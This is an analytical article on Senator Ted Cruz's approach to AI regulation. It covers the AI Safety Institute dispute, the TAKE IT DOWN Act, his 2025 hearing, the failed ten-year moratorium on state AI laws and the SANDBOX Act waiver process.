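# Ted Cruz on AI safety regulation and the preemption of state AI laws

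## Cruz's Senate role and his views on AI up to the May 2025 hearing

Ted Cruz is a Republican senator from Texas. Since January 2025 he has chaired the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which handles most technology bills. As Solicitor General of Texas from 2003 to 2008, he argued the state's cases before the Supreme Court. He entered the Senate in 2013, ran for president in 2016, and in 2023 became the Commerce Committee's ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. He is known in AI policy for opposing general federal safety rules for AI developers and for trying to override state AI laws.

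A committee chair calls the hearings, picks most of the witnesses and schedules the markups, where the committee amends a bill and votes on sending it to the full Senate. A bill the chair does not schedule seldom gets further. The minority has weaker tools, but a single senator's objection can stop a bill from passing by unanimous consent, which is how the Senate passes many bills without a recorded vote. The sponsors then have to find time for a full debate or attach the bill to one that Congress must pass. This makes an objection powerful late in a session, when floor time is short.

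Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law on the same subject. Congress can preempt narrowly, displacing only the state rules that contradict a federal standard, or broadly, barring states from regulating a subject at all. Cruz and the AI industry want preemption because AI rules differ from state to state, which they call a patchwork, and a company selling nationwide must satisfy all of them or build to the strictest. Opponents point out that Congress has written few AI rules, so broad preemption could remove a state's protection without replacing it.

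### The 2024 dispute over the AI Safety Institute

Cruz's first large fight over AI concerned the AI Safety Institute, a small federal office that the Commerce Department set up in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test advanced AI models and write guidance on evaluating them. The Institute grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, so a new president could undo it without Congress. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, as the government technology outlet MeriTalk noted. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, wanted to establish the Institute in law.

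Their bill was the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). As introduced that April, it directed the Institute to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. The Institute would evaluate models using public information and information that companies provided voluntarily. Its listed functions did not include licensing models, blocking releases or imposing fines.

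Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported the day before the markup that Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, enough to take up hours of committee time. One would have replaced the entire bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's order, the White House's AI Bill of Rights (a 2022 statement of principles) and anything similar, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). No other senator supported it. The 2025 moratorium had the same ten-year term but applied to the states. The Senate defeated it 99–1, as Gross (2025) reported in *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*.

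At the markup on 31 July 2024, Cruz's main charge was regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the officials who regulate it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* gives his full argument that rich AI companies describe their products as uniquely dangerous, place former employees in the executive branch and Congress to write rules for "responsible" use, and then applaud the rules. He argued that this protects incumbents from competitors while innovation moves to China. He also said that "these existential dangers are all theoretical." He had apparently been less dismissive before. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) described an advocacy group's plan for advertisements recalling that conservatives, including Cruz, had been alarmed about superhuman AI "going rogue."

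Some evidence supports the capture argument. The newsletter Transformer noted that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill in the week of the markup. But capture works by imposing costs on smaller rivals, and voluntary guidelines impose few, at least until courts or large customers start treating them as the expected standard. Axios reported that small companies also supported the Institute.

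The committee approved the bill by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024). It also accepted a Cruz amendment, which became section 304 of the reported text. That section orders the White House science office to forbid any federal agency policy on AI that would "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" any of thirteen ideas. The first nine, such as the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist, closely follow the "divisive concepts" listed in an order President Trump issued in 2020. The last four concern AI directly. Agencies could no longer encourage developers to design systems to prevent disparate impacts (worse results for one group from a rule that is neutral on its face), to adjust training data for that purpose, or to assess such impacts before release. They also could not promote federal review of developers' data for conformity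 with an agency's view of bias or misinformation. A neighboring section requires audits of outside fellows working on AI in federal agencies, including who pays them, which matches Cruz's complaint about industry staff in government.

Cruz still did not support the bill after winning the amendment. After the November election, the sponsors hoped to pass it in the last weeks of the Congress, and NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* named the annual defense bill as a possible vehicle. Cruz was one of a few Republican holdouts who kept this and other AI measures out of must-pass legislation. He told Axios he saw them as an extension of the Democrats' regulatory approach.

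Cantwell consistently answered that the Institute would promote voluntary standards and bring companies and government experts together. Young offered to rename and edit the bill, and said that nobody had ever "offered a substantive objection." That seems unfair to Cruz, who thought federal guidance on responsible AI was a mistake even when companies were free to ignore it. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025. The Trump administration kept the Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A new version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), appeared in February 2026.

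### From safety standards to speech control

Cruz objected so strongly to voluntary guidance largely because he believes AI safety rules lead to censorship. He was already worried in September 2023, when he wrote to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), about the agency's plans to police AI for discrimination and misinformation, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. At the 2024 markup he told colleagues that the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute," and he complained that NIST's new guidance on generative AI listed misinformation, environmental impact and the amplification of historical biases among the technology's risks.

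Cruz makes this argument most fully in his letter of 21 November 2024 to Attorney General Merrick Garland, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He writes that people who warn of severe risks to "safety" mean disinformation, bias and harm to the environment, and that they want governments to adopt enforceable standards against these. He argues that an official who enforces a standard against disinformation must decide what is false, and so gains the power to "censor disfavored code and AI-generated material." As precedents, he cites the federal cybersecurity agency's dealings with social media companies during the 2020 election and the pandemic, and the European Union's action against Elon Musk's platform X.

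The definition is partly right. Commerce Department guidance did list "mis- and disinformation or hate speech" as a risk for developers to reduce, but it also listed many others. NIST AI 800-1, the draft guidance on misuse that Cruz criticized in his letter, covered help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also covered sexual images of real people made without their consent, which his own legislation targeted.

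The inference fails on enforceability. NIST's guidance was voluntary, and so were the agreements OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, under which the Institute tested unreleased models. Biden's order did place one substantial binding requirement on developers. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report it to the Commerce Department and share the results of safety tests. This gave officials information but no control over what a model could tell its users. The order's provisions on labeling AI-generated content called for guidance, mainly for the government's own publications.

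Cruz's cybersecurity example suggests a better argument, which is that officials can press companies informally, and a company that depends on federal goodwill may treat a suggestion as an instruction. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, a June 2024 case about such pressure on social media platforms, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing and did not decide whether the pressure violated the First Amendment. Banning federal agencies from reviewing training data for "misinformation" is a sensible precaution against this kind of pressure, and the committee had already written a version of that ban into the bill at Cruz's request. It is harder to see why the danger of informal pressure should rule out testing whether AI models help with weapons.

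The charge of "woke" requirements is better supported. Biden's order devoted a section to equity and civil rights, and directed agencies to act against algorithmic discrimination in housing, hiring and public benefits. Supporters saw this as enforcing existing civil rights law in a new setting, while Cruz saw it as a political program. His amendment would have stopped agencies from even recommending a disparate-impact assessment. Hyperdimensional's *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments* identified the clauses on these assessments as the ones that made the amendment's purpose clear. This part of the dispute is about discrimination law, so evidence on how dangerous AI models are would not settle it.

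The letter also claimed foreign influence. In the Senate Commerce Committee's press release *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), Cruz asked for an investigation of the Centre for the Governance of AI under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. The Centre, a British research non-profit, was co-hosting a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. The letter shows that the Centre's staff had lobbied in Washington and commented on federal AI policy, that its leaders live in Britain, and that it had research collaborations with the British institute. Registration depends on whether someone acts at a foreign principal's direction or with its money. On that point, the letter cites the collaborations and the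 shared conference but identifies no order or payment from the British government.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

At the same markup, the committee also approved an AI bill that Cruz had written with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. That morning he called it "a tailored solution to a real problem" and contrasted it with most of the other AI bills under consideration.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a computer-made forgery. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show, among other things, that the publication caused harm or was intended to, and the offense does not cover images that are a matter of public concern. Publication carries up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The Act also requires websites and apps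 that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, or someone acting for that person, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this removal requirement.

The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in February 2025, and the House passed it 409 to 2 in April. Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The criminal provisions took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to set up their removal systems, so the 48-hour removal requirement began in May 2026.

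Free-speech groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected mostly to the requirement that platforms remove images within 48 hours of a request. This requirement lacks some of the limits in the act's criminal provisions, such as the exception for matters of public concern. The act sets no specific penalty for false requests and gives the person who posted the image no formal right to respond. Platforms risk FTC action if they leave an image up but are immune from suit if they remove it in good faith, so their safest course is to delete it before investigating the request. Trump gave the critics an example of possible misuse in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

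Cruz's critics here make much the same argument he makes about safety standards, that a well-intentioned rule gives someone the power to suppress lawful speech and that whoever holds this power will overuse it. His best defense is that the category is narrow. A victim's complaint starts the process, and no official has to decide whether a political statement is true.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a fair guide to the AI rules Cruz will support. He calls his approach light-touch regulation, meaning few rules in advance, existing law applied to harms, and new law only for specific abuses. The act targets an abuse with an identifiable victim and a culprit to prosecute, and it places no new duties on the developer of the underlying AI model. Cruz also repeatedly makes exceptions to his approach for children. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, lists him as sponsor of the CHATBOT Act, which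 would set federal requirements for children's and teenagers' access to AI chatbots. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz wrote, has no clause overriding state law, so the patchwork of state laws on intimate images remained in force.

### The hearing of 8 May 2025

As chair, Cruz could shape the debate over AI. In *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), the Senate Commerce Committee said his first big AI hearing would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed innovation. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. All four companies sell AI or the chips and computing power needed to run it. No state official or independent safety researcher testified.

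Cruz asked how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be. "Disastrous," Altman replied, according to the transcript in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Su agreed, and Smith warned against pre-approval by states as well. Two years earlier, Altman had urged the Senate to license powerful models. He now said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules and asked for one light-touch federal framework. Intrator said data centers cost so much that a company fears building one in a state whose later rules might prevent its full use.

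The witnesses did not go as far as Cruz. He told them that "standards is often code word for regulations," but when Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards, Su, Intrator and Smith all said yes, and Altman said it could be helpful. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said that nobody on his side was proposing European-style pre-approval, and Altman told him that self-regulation was not enough. Cruz's example of the danger, California's SB 1047, was a poor one. He said that it had been "overwhelmingly defeated" and compared it to a motor-vehicle registry for AI models. Both houses of the California legislature passed the bill before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the final text required developers of the most expensive models to have safety plans, but not to seek approval before release.

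His larger argument drew on the 1990s, when, he said, Washington chose to regulate the internet lightly and Europe chose heavy rules. Congress deregulated in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and in 1998 it passed what he called a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes so that state laws would not "balkanize" online commerce. The American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, and the American one is now more than 50 percent larger, a gap he attributed almost entirely to technology and shale. He said he would soon introduce a bill modeled on the 1990s approach to create a regulatory sandbox, a program that waives or modifies rules for a limited time so that companies can test products under supervision.

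The history is more mixed than that. The 1998 tax moratorium was initially set for three years, but Congress kept renewing it and made it permanent in 2016. It barred taxes on internet access and discriminatory taxes on online trade, but did not affect the states' consumer-protection and fraud laws. Congress also legislated against particular harms. In 1998 it required websites to get parental consent before collecting data from children under 13, and it created the notice-and-takedown system for copyright that the TAKE IT DOWN Act resembles. The 1996 act included criminal penalties for sending indecent material to minors, which the Supreme Court struck down a year later. The 1990s are therefore a reasonable precedent for targeted federal laws with few general rules, which is what Cruz says he wants, but a weak one for blocking state laws.

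The comparison with Europe is also loose. Shale had nothing to do with internet policy, and the size of the gap depends heavily on exchange rates and on Britain's departure from the EU. Europe's best-known technology rules, on privacy, platforms and AI, took effect from 2018 onward, long after American companies came to dominate the internet. These rules may well have slowed European firms since. Altman complained that OpenAI's new features routinely reach Europe late.

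Some of the strongest evidence against the analogy came from people friendly to the industry. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked Altman whether the internet age had done a good job of protecting children. "Not particularly," Altman said. Smith recalled that the United States never passed a national privacy law while Europe passed two, so most sizable American companies now follow the European rules at home. Cantwell used the internet to argue the opposite of Cruz's case, saying it had grown so fast because of shared technical standards such as HTTP.

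AI may also be a poor fit for the comparison with the internet. Most internet harms came from what people did over the network, and those people could be held legally responsible afterwards. With a powerful AI model, the developer's training and safeguards determine much of what every later user can do. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, prosecution afterwards comes too late, which is the case for testing before release. The counterargument is that nobody yet knows which tests matter and that adopting a bad standard early can hold a field back, which Altman also argued. But when John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked him about voluntary evaluations by independent experts, Altman called outside testing an important part of OpenAI's process and said it found problems that the company's own staff had missed.

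## The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and its 99–1 defeat

Two weeks after Cruz's May 2025 hearing, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban took up a few paragraphs of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. Cruz took charge of getting the ban through the Senate and rewrote it several times in June to satisfy the Senate's budget rules and to win over Republicans who disliked it.

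### Reconciliation and the Byrd Rule

A separate bill overriding state AI laws would have needed 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. A budget reconciliation bill can pass by simple majority. The R Street Institute's *Limits of Budget Reconciliation Under the Byrd Rule's "Merely Incidental" Test* explains that this gives the majority party a reason to load such a bill with policies it could not pass otherwise. The Senate responded by adopting the Byrd Rule, which lets any senator object to a provision that does not affect the budget, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to some other aim. Keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. The Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises on which provisions break the rule.

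An exception to the rule shaped what Cruz did next. A provision with no direct budget effect can stay in the bill if it is a necessary term or condition of one that has such an effect, as when Congress attaches conditions to a grant. The House ban fitted this exception badly because it came with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its own computer systems. Lawfare, a legal publication, wrote that it "strains credulity" to call a nationwide ban on state laws a necessary condition of that spending. To use the exception, Cruz needed to tie the ban to money that went to the states.

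### Three versions of the ban

The House text, which AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces, barred every state and locality from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Automated decision systems included ordinary statistical software if its score or recommendation materially influenced a human decision. States could still enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy, general laws that treated AI like other technology doing a comparable job, and any provision that carried a criminal penalty. The loosely drafted text joins the non-criminal exceptions with "and", so on a literal reading a law had to meet all of them, which almost no consumer-protection law would do.

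Cruz's version of 5 June moved the ban into the statute that governs the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for state broadband projects. It kept the ten-year term and added $500 million to the program for AI infrastructure. Roll Call (2025) reported that states could receive the added money only if they paused their AI rules. The draft also let the Commerce Department take back BEAD money already committed to states that regulated AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* that the draft still contained a separate ban that bound states whether or not they took any money. On 25 June the committee released a revision that linked the ban more closely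 to the funding and called it a "temporary pause."

Four days later Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium. Its text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, cut the pause to five years and applied it only to states that received some of the new $500 million. It let those states enforce "generally applicable" laws, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Any such law had to deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden." The text did not include the House's exception for criminal provisions.

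### Whether the condition reached all the broadband money

In the last week of June, Cruz and his critics argued about whether a state could lose its share of the $42 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reported Cruz's position that the pause was voluntary and that a state which declined the new money had no conditions to meet. His office added that the provision applied only to the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell, by then the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed, using Utah as her example in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. Utah had $317 million in committed BEAD money and already had laws requiring businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. On her reading of the 25 June text, the state could not pass that money on to broadband companies until it certified that it had stopped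 enforcing those laws.

The parliamentarian had cleared the provision around 21 June, but she reopened her review that week. On 27 June, Senate Democrats announced her advice that the provision could stay "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million," according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz welcomed the ruling and said the issue was settled.

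The text of the 29 June deal supports each side on a different point. Its funding condition covers only the new money, and only states that have received some of it must certify compliance. Utah could have declined the money and kept enforcing its laws. This answers most of Cantwell's memo. But another clause lets the Commerce Department "deobligate grant funds awarded to" a state that took new money and then broke the pause, which means withdrawing money already committed. The clause does not limit the withdrawal to the new funds. Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, had pointed out the same flaw in the previous draft. *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) said the power "clearly and unambiguously" covered the full $42.45 billion.

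So a state could refuse the extra money without penalty, but a state that took it put its whole BEAD grant at risk. Cruz's office nearly conceded this on 30 June, when it told Broadband Breakfast that states could lose BEAD funding only if they took the extra money (*Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, 2025). This claim was narrower than the one it had made five days earlier, and it is hard to reconcile with the parliamentarian's advice as the Democrats reported it.

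Cantwell also argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could force states to accept the new money by refusing to approve their broadband plans. The text gives him no explicit power to do that, but states did need the department's approval before they could build, and Cruz himself had warned in 2024 about federal officials who apply this kind of informal pressure.

The sums also cast doubt on what the provision could have achieved. The bill set aside $25 million of the new fund for negotiating bulk discounts, so an even split of the rest among fifty states would have given each less than $10 million. Few states that valued their AI laws would have risked hundreds of millions for that. California, whose laws worried the industry most, could have refused. Lutnick promoted the provision as "a single national standard for AI" while Cruz was describing it as optional. It is hard to see how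 it could have been both, since much of the patchwork of state laws would have survived if states were truly free to decline.

### The ELVIS Act and the burden test

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which the state's music industry championed, shows how much the moratorium's effect depended on its exceptions. The act makes people liable for publishing someone's voice or likeness, including a computer-made imitation, without permission, and separately for distributing software whose main purpose is to produce such imitations. Violations are also a misdemeanor.

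Under the House text, Tennessee could not opt out, but its prosecutors could probably have kept enforcing the act because of the exception for provisions with criminal penalties. Civil suits would have been less likely to survive. The rule on publishing a voice could reasonably have counted as a general law, since it applies whatever technology produced the recording, but the rule on software is mostly about AI.

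Under Cruz's Senate drafts, Tennessee could have protected its ELVIS Act by declining the new funds if the pause bound only states that took them. If the Center for American Progress was right about the 5 June draft, declining would not have helped. Cruz's committee maintained in late June that its language preserved state laws on likeness and the right of publicity (a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity). Blackburn evidently wanted firmer protection. Axios (2025) reported that she had privately offered Cruz a two-year pause that exempted existing state AI laws, including the ELVIS Act.

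The deal did not go that far, because it named voice and likeness laws as examples but put the burden test at the end of the same sentence. On the night the text appeared, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in a second commentary, also titled *The AI Moratorium*, that the test applied to every example in the list. A comma separates the test from the last item, the common law (general rules that judges have developed, such as negligence), which is unlikely to single out AI anyway. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden is disproportionate almost by definition. They concluded that the deal would probably not have protected the laws Blackburn wanted it to protect.

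Supporters of the deal read the text differently. Adam Thierer, who first proposed a moratorium in 2024, wrote in the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that the examples only clarified an existing exemption. He thought states were more likely to stretch that exemption than to lose it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, told Reason that the longer list made the laws Blackburn cared about safer. This view has some merit, since judges are reluctant to read a statute in a way that makes its own examples meaningless. But Thierer's account leaves the burden test with no effect, and judges are reluctant to accept that too. The rule on publishing a voice might well have survived, but the rule on software seems much less likely to have done so.

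The test may have made things worse for many other laws. Arnold and Bullock noted that earlier drafts exempted generally applicable laws without this test, and that privacy and facial-recognition laws might now fail it. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, complained that even long-standing common law would have to pass it. A coalition of more than 130 groups observed that states wrote many of their child-safety laws in response to algorithms, so these laws burden AI systems by design.

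Companies could probably have taken these questions to court themselves. The text said that a participating state may not "enforce" its AI laws, and courts have let airlines sue to block state rules under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) argues that this created another Byrd Rule problem, because a state's promise not to enforce its laws can be a condition of a grant, but a right for outside companies to sue the state cannot.

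### Supporters and opponents

Businesses supported the moratorium mainly because of compliance costs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that conflicting state rules hit small firms hardest, because they cannot afford the lawyers to follow them. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, called the patchwork "a complete barrier to entry." Manufacturers, retailers and the consumer-electronics industry also backed the provision, as did Americans for Prosperity and the Club for Growth, two conservative groups whose statements Cruz's committee collected in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute argued more modestly that a pause would give Congress time to get the rules right. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, also supported a pause, according to S&P Global, although his state had passed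 one of the broadest AI laws in the country.

Supporters of the moratorium tended to exaggerate how many AI laws states had passed. Thierer wrote of more than 1,000 AI-related laws "popping up," but most of these were bills. The Markup, citing Stanford researchers, counted 131 AI laws enacted by 43 states since 2016. Most of the burden was still to come, which weakens the claim that state rules were already stifling startups but was also a reason to act before the bills passed. Cruz made that point when he warned of "EU-style regulation" by the states.

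State officials were the best-organized opponents, and many were Republicans. Forty attorneys general signed a letter calling the ban "irresponsible," and more than 260 legislators from all 50 states signed another, according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*. The legislators warned that the ban would remove protections against harms such as deepfake scams and algorithmic discrimination. Seventeen Republican governors also objected, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. *Ted Cruz can't get all Republicans to back his fight* reported that Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, feared technology companies would claim immunity from ordinary consumer law whenever a product contained some AI.

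Parents and child-safety groups gave the campaign against the moratorium much of its force. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with impunity." Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, criticized the threat to existing broadband grants and the gap that the burden test opened in the exceptions.

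On the right, many opponents distrusted the big technology companies. The conservative activist Mike Davis called the provision "AI amnesty" on Steve Bannon's podcast and urged Trump by text message to stay neutral, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank, also opposed it. By 9 June, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was planning to write an amendment with Democrats to remove it, Axios (2025) reported. MeriTalk reported that Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for the bill in the House without noticing the ban, which she called "a pause for 10 years in federalism," and that she threatened to vote against the final version if it stayed. She also came closest to an AI-safety argument, writing in a post that the Associated Press quoted that nobody could foresee AI's abilities a decade ahead, so tying the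 states' hands was "potentially dangerous."

Some supporters of the moratorium objected to the bill it was part of. ICLE's *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium* (2025), from a law and economics center, welcomed the pause but warned that linking it to broadband could harm both policies. Others would have accepted preemption on different terms. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology told StateScoop that it might have had a role alongside a substantive federal standard. Texas state senator Angela Paxton, a Republican, urged Cruz to drop the provision, though she wanted limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce. The bill contained no substantive federal standard, and the reconciliation process would hardly have allowed Cruz to write one, which is a serious drawback of choosing that process.

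### The last two days

Blackburn announced the deal on Sunday, 29 June, and opposition grew through Monday. Many of the people it was meant to satisfy rejected it. The Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats collected their statements in *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said the senators had written the language without its input, and the Songwriters of North America said the deal would weaken protections for creators. Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids," after the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

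By Monday night Blackburn had withdrawn her support. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most," and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. She did not explain what had changed since Sunday, but her statement closely matched what the children's and artists' groups had been saying all day. Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already filed an amendment to remove the whole provision. Blackburn then introduced the same amendment with Cantwell. Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, joined them as sponsors.

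The Senate removed the provision 99–1 after four in the morning on 1 July, during a long run of amendment votes on the budget bill. The only senator to vote against removal was Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed Trump's wider bill and had just announced that he would not run again.

Cruz withdrew the compromise and voted with the majority. He told the Senate that Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement" and that "outside interests" had killed it. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) noted that he blamed China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups," but did not mention the Republican governors and attorneys general. About his own vote, he acknowledged that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter" (The Hill, quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that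 regulate AI shot down*). He had little to gain by holding out. If every Democrat voted to remove the provision, the amendment needed four Republicans, and five had opposed the moratorium: Blackburn, Hawley, Collins, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Rand Paul of Kentucky.

The same count casts doubt on Cruz's claim that the deal would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stood by it. Without her, opponents would still have had three Republicans and perhaps Collins, so the vote would probably have been close.

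The 99–1 vote is a poor measure of how the Senate felt about preemption. Once the amendment was sure to pass, senators who favored the moratorium could only hurt themselves politically by voting to keep it, and the 99 included Cruz, its main advocate. Evidence from before the vote points to a narrow majority against this particular text. The result does suggest that almost no senators thought the provision worth defending on the record against governors of their own party and bereaved parents. Blackburn and Cantwell both said they wanted national legislation, but they wanted Congress to write it before displacing state laws, whereas Cruz wanted the state laws displaced first.

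The Senate passed the budget bill later that day, and Trump signed it on 4 July without the moratorium. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had already promised to try again, according to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog.

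## The SANDBOX Act and the renewed push for preemption, July to December 2025

Less than three weeks after Trump signed the budget bill, the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan recommended regulatory sandboxes for AI, which Cruz had proposed in May, and directed agencies to limit AI-related funding to states whose rules might undermine that funding. On 10 September Cruz released a framework for AI legislation and the first bill under it, the SANDBOX Act. The framework included stopping the patchwork of state laws, but the bill dealt only with federal rules. In November Republican leaders and the White House resumed the effort to curb state laws, first through the annual defense bill and then through an executive order.

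### The five pillars

In his opening statement that day, published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *Sen. Cruz*, Cruz called the framework a starting point for talks with colleagues and the administration. Under its first pillar, on innovation and growth, Congress would create a federal sandbox, speed up permits for AI infrastructure and open federal datasets for training models. The second pillar, on free speech, grew out of his argument that safety rules lead to censorship. It would overhaul NIST's goals for AI, resist foreign censorship of Americans and stop officials from pressing companies to suppress speech. The third would "clarify" federal standards to prevent burdensome state rules and counter foreign regulation of American companies. The fourth deals with abuses, mainly impersonation scams and sexual images of schoolchildren. The fifth would give bioethics more weight in federal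 policy and oppose AI-driven eugenics.

Only the sandbox had bill text, as Erwin noted in *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*, and the other pillars were aims, some of them vague. Kraus (2026) pointed out in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that the TAKE IT DOWN Act already protects schoolchildren from sexual deepfakes, so it is unclear what expanding its principles would add. Work on the last pillar came in July 2026, when Cruz and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, proposed an advisory commission on technology and human dignity, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Warnock Introduce Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act*.

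The third pillar left out the most contested detail, a description of the federal standard that would override state laws, as Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) noted. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), told Cruz at the hearing that the administration did not believe in letting the patchwork of state laws continue. Blackburn replied that the states had stepped in because Congress had been unable to protect creative work.

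### How a company would get a waiver

The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (S. 2750, 2025) would let companies ask for a temporary waiver or modification of federal rules that hinder their use of AI. It covers nearly all agency regulations and guidance, including regulations that Congress ordered an agency to write, but not statutes. Banks and trucking firms could apply as well as AI developers, because the bill extends to any business model or production method that uses AI even in part. Applicants must fall under federal jurisdiction and either have a business in the United States or plan to set one up within 180 days of signing a waiver agreement.

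A hypothetical Ohio company sells software, already cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that looks for strokes on brain scans. FDA regulations require a new submission before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, unless the agency has approved a plan for such changes in advance. The company wants to retrain its model every month, so it asks for a waiver of that requirement.

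A company's application must explain why it needs the waiver and what benefits the product would have, which could include helping consumers, creating jobs, or making the company itself more efficient. The company must also list the foreseeable risks, including bodily harm, physical damage to property, and unfair or deceptive practices, and explain how it would reduce those risks and why the benefits outweigh them.

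Suppose the program is running and OSTP receives the complete application on 1 March 2027. OSTP must send it to the FDA by 15 March. The FDA then has 90 days, until 13 June, to consult industry and technical experts and make a decision, and it can request one 30-day extension. If the FDA misses the deadline, OSTP must presume that the FDA does not object and may proceed. If the FDA would approve the waiver with better safeguards, it recommends them, and the company gets 60 days to revise its application before a second review of up to 60 days.

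Now suppose the FDA refuses outright on 13 June, and the company's appeal reaches OSTP on 1 July. The director of OSTP has until 30 August to decide whether the company has answered the FDA's concerns, and can approve the waiver over the FDA's refusal. The waiver takes effect only when the company, the director and the head of the FDA sign an agreement on how the company will limit the risks. If OSTP takes the 45 days it ordinarily has to supply that agreement, the company could start on 14 October 2027, seven and a half months after applying. The bill has no procedure for an agency head who loses the appeal and then refuses to sign.

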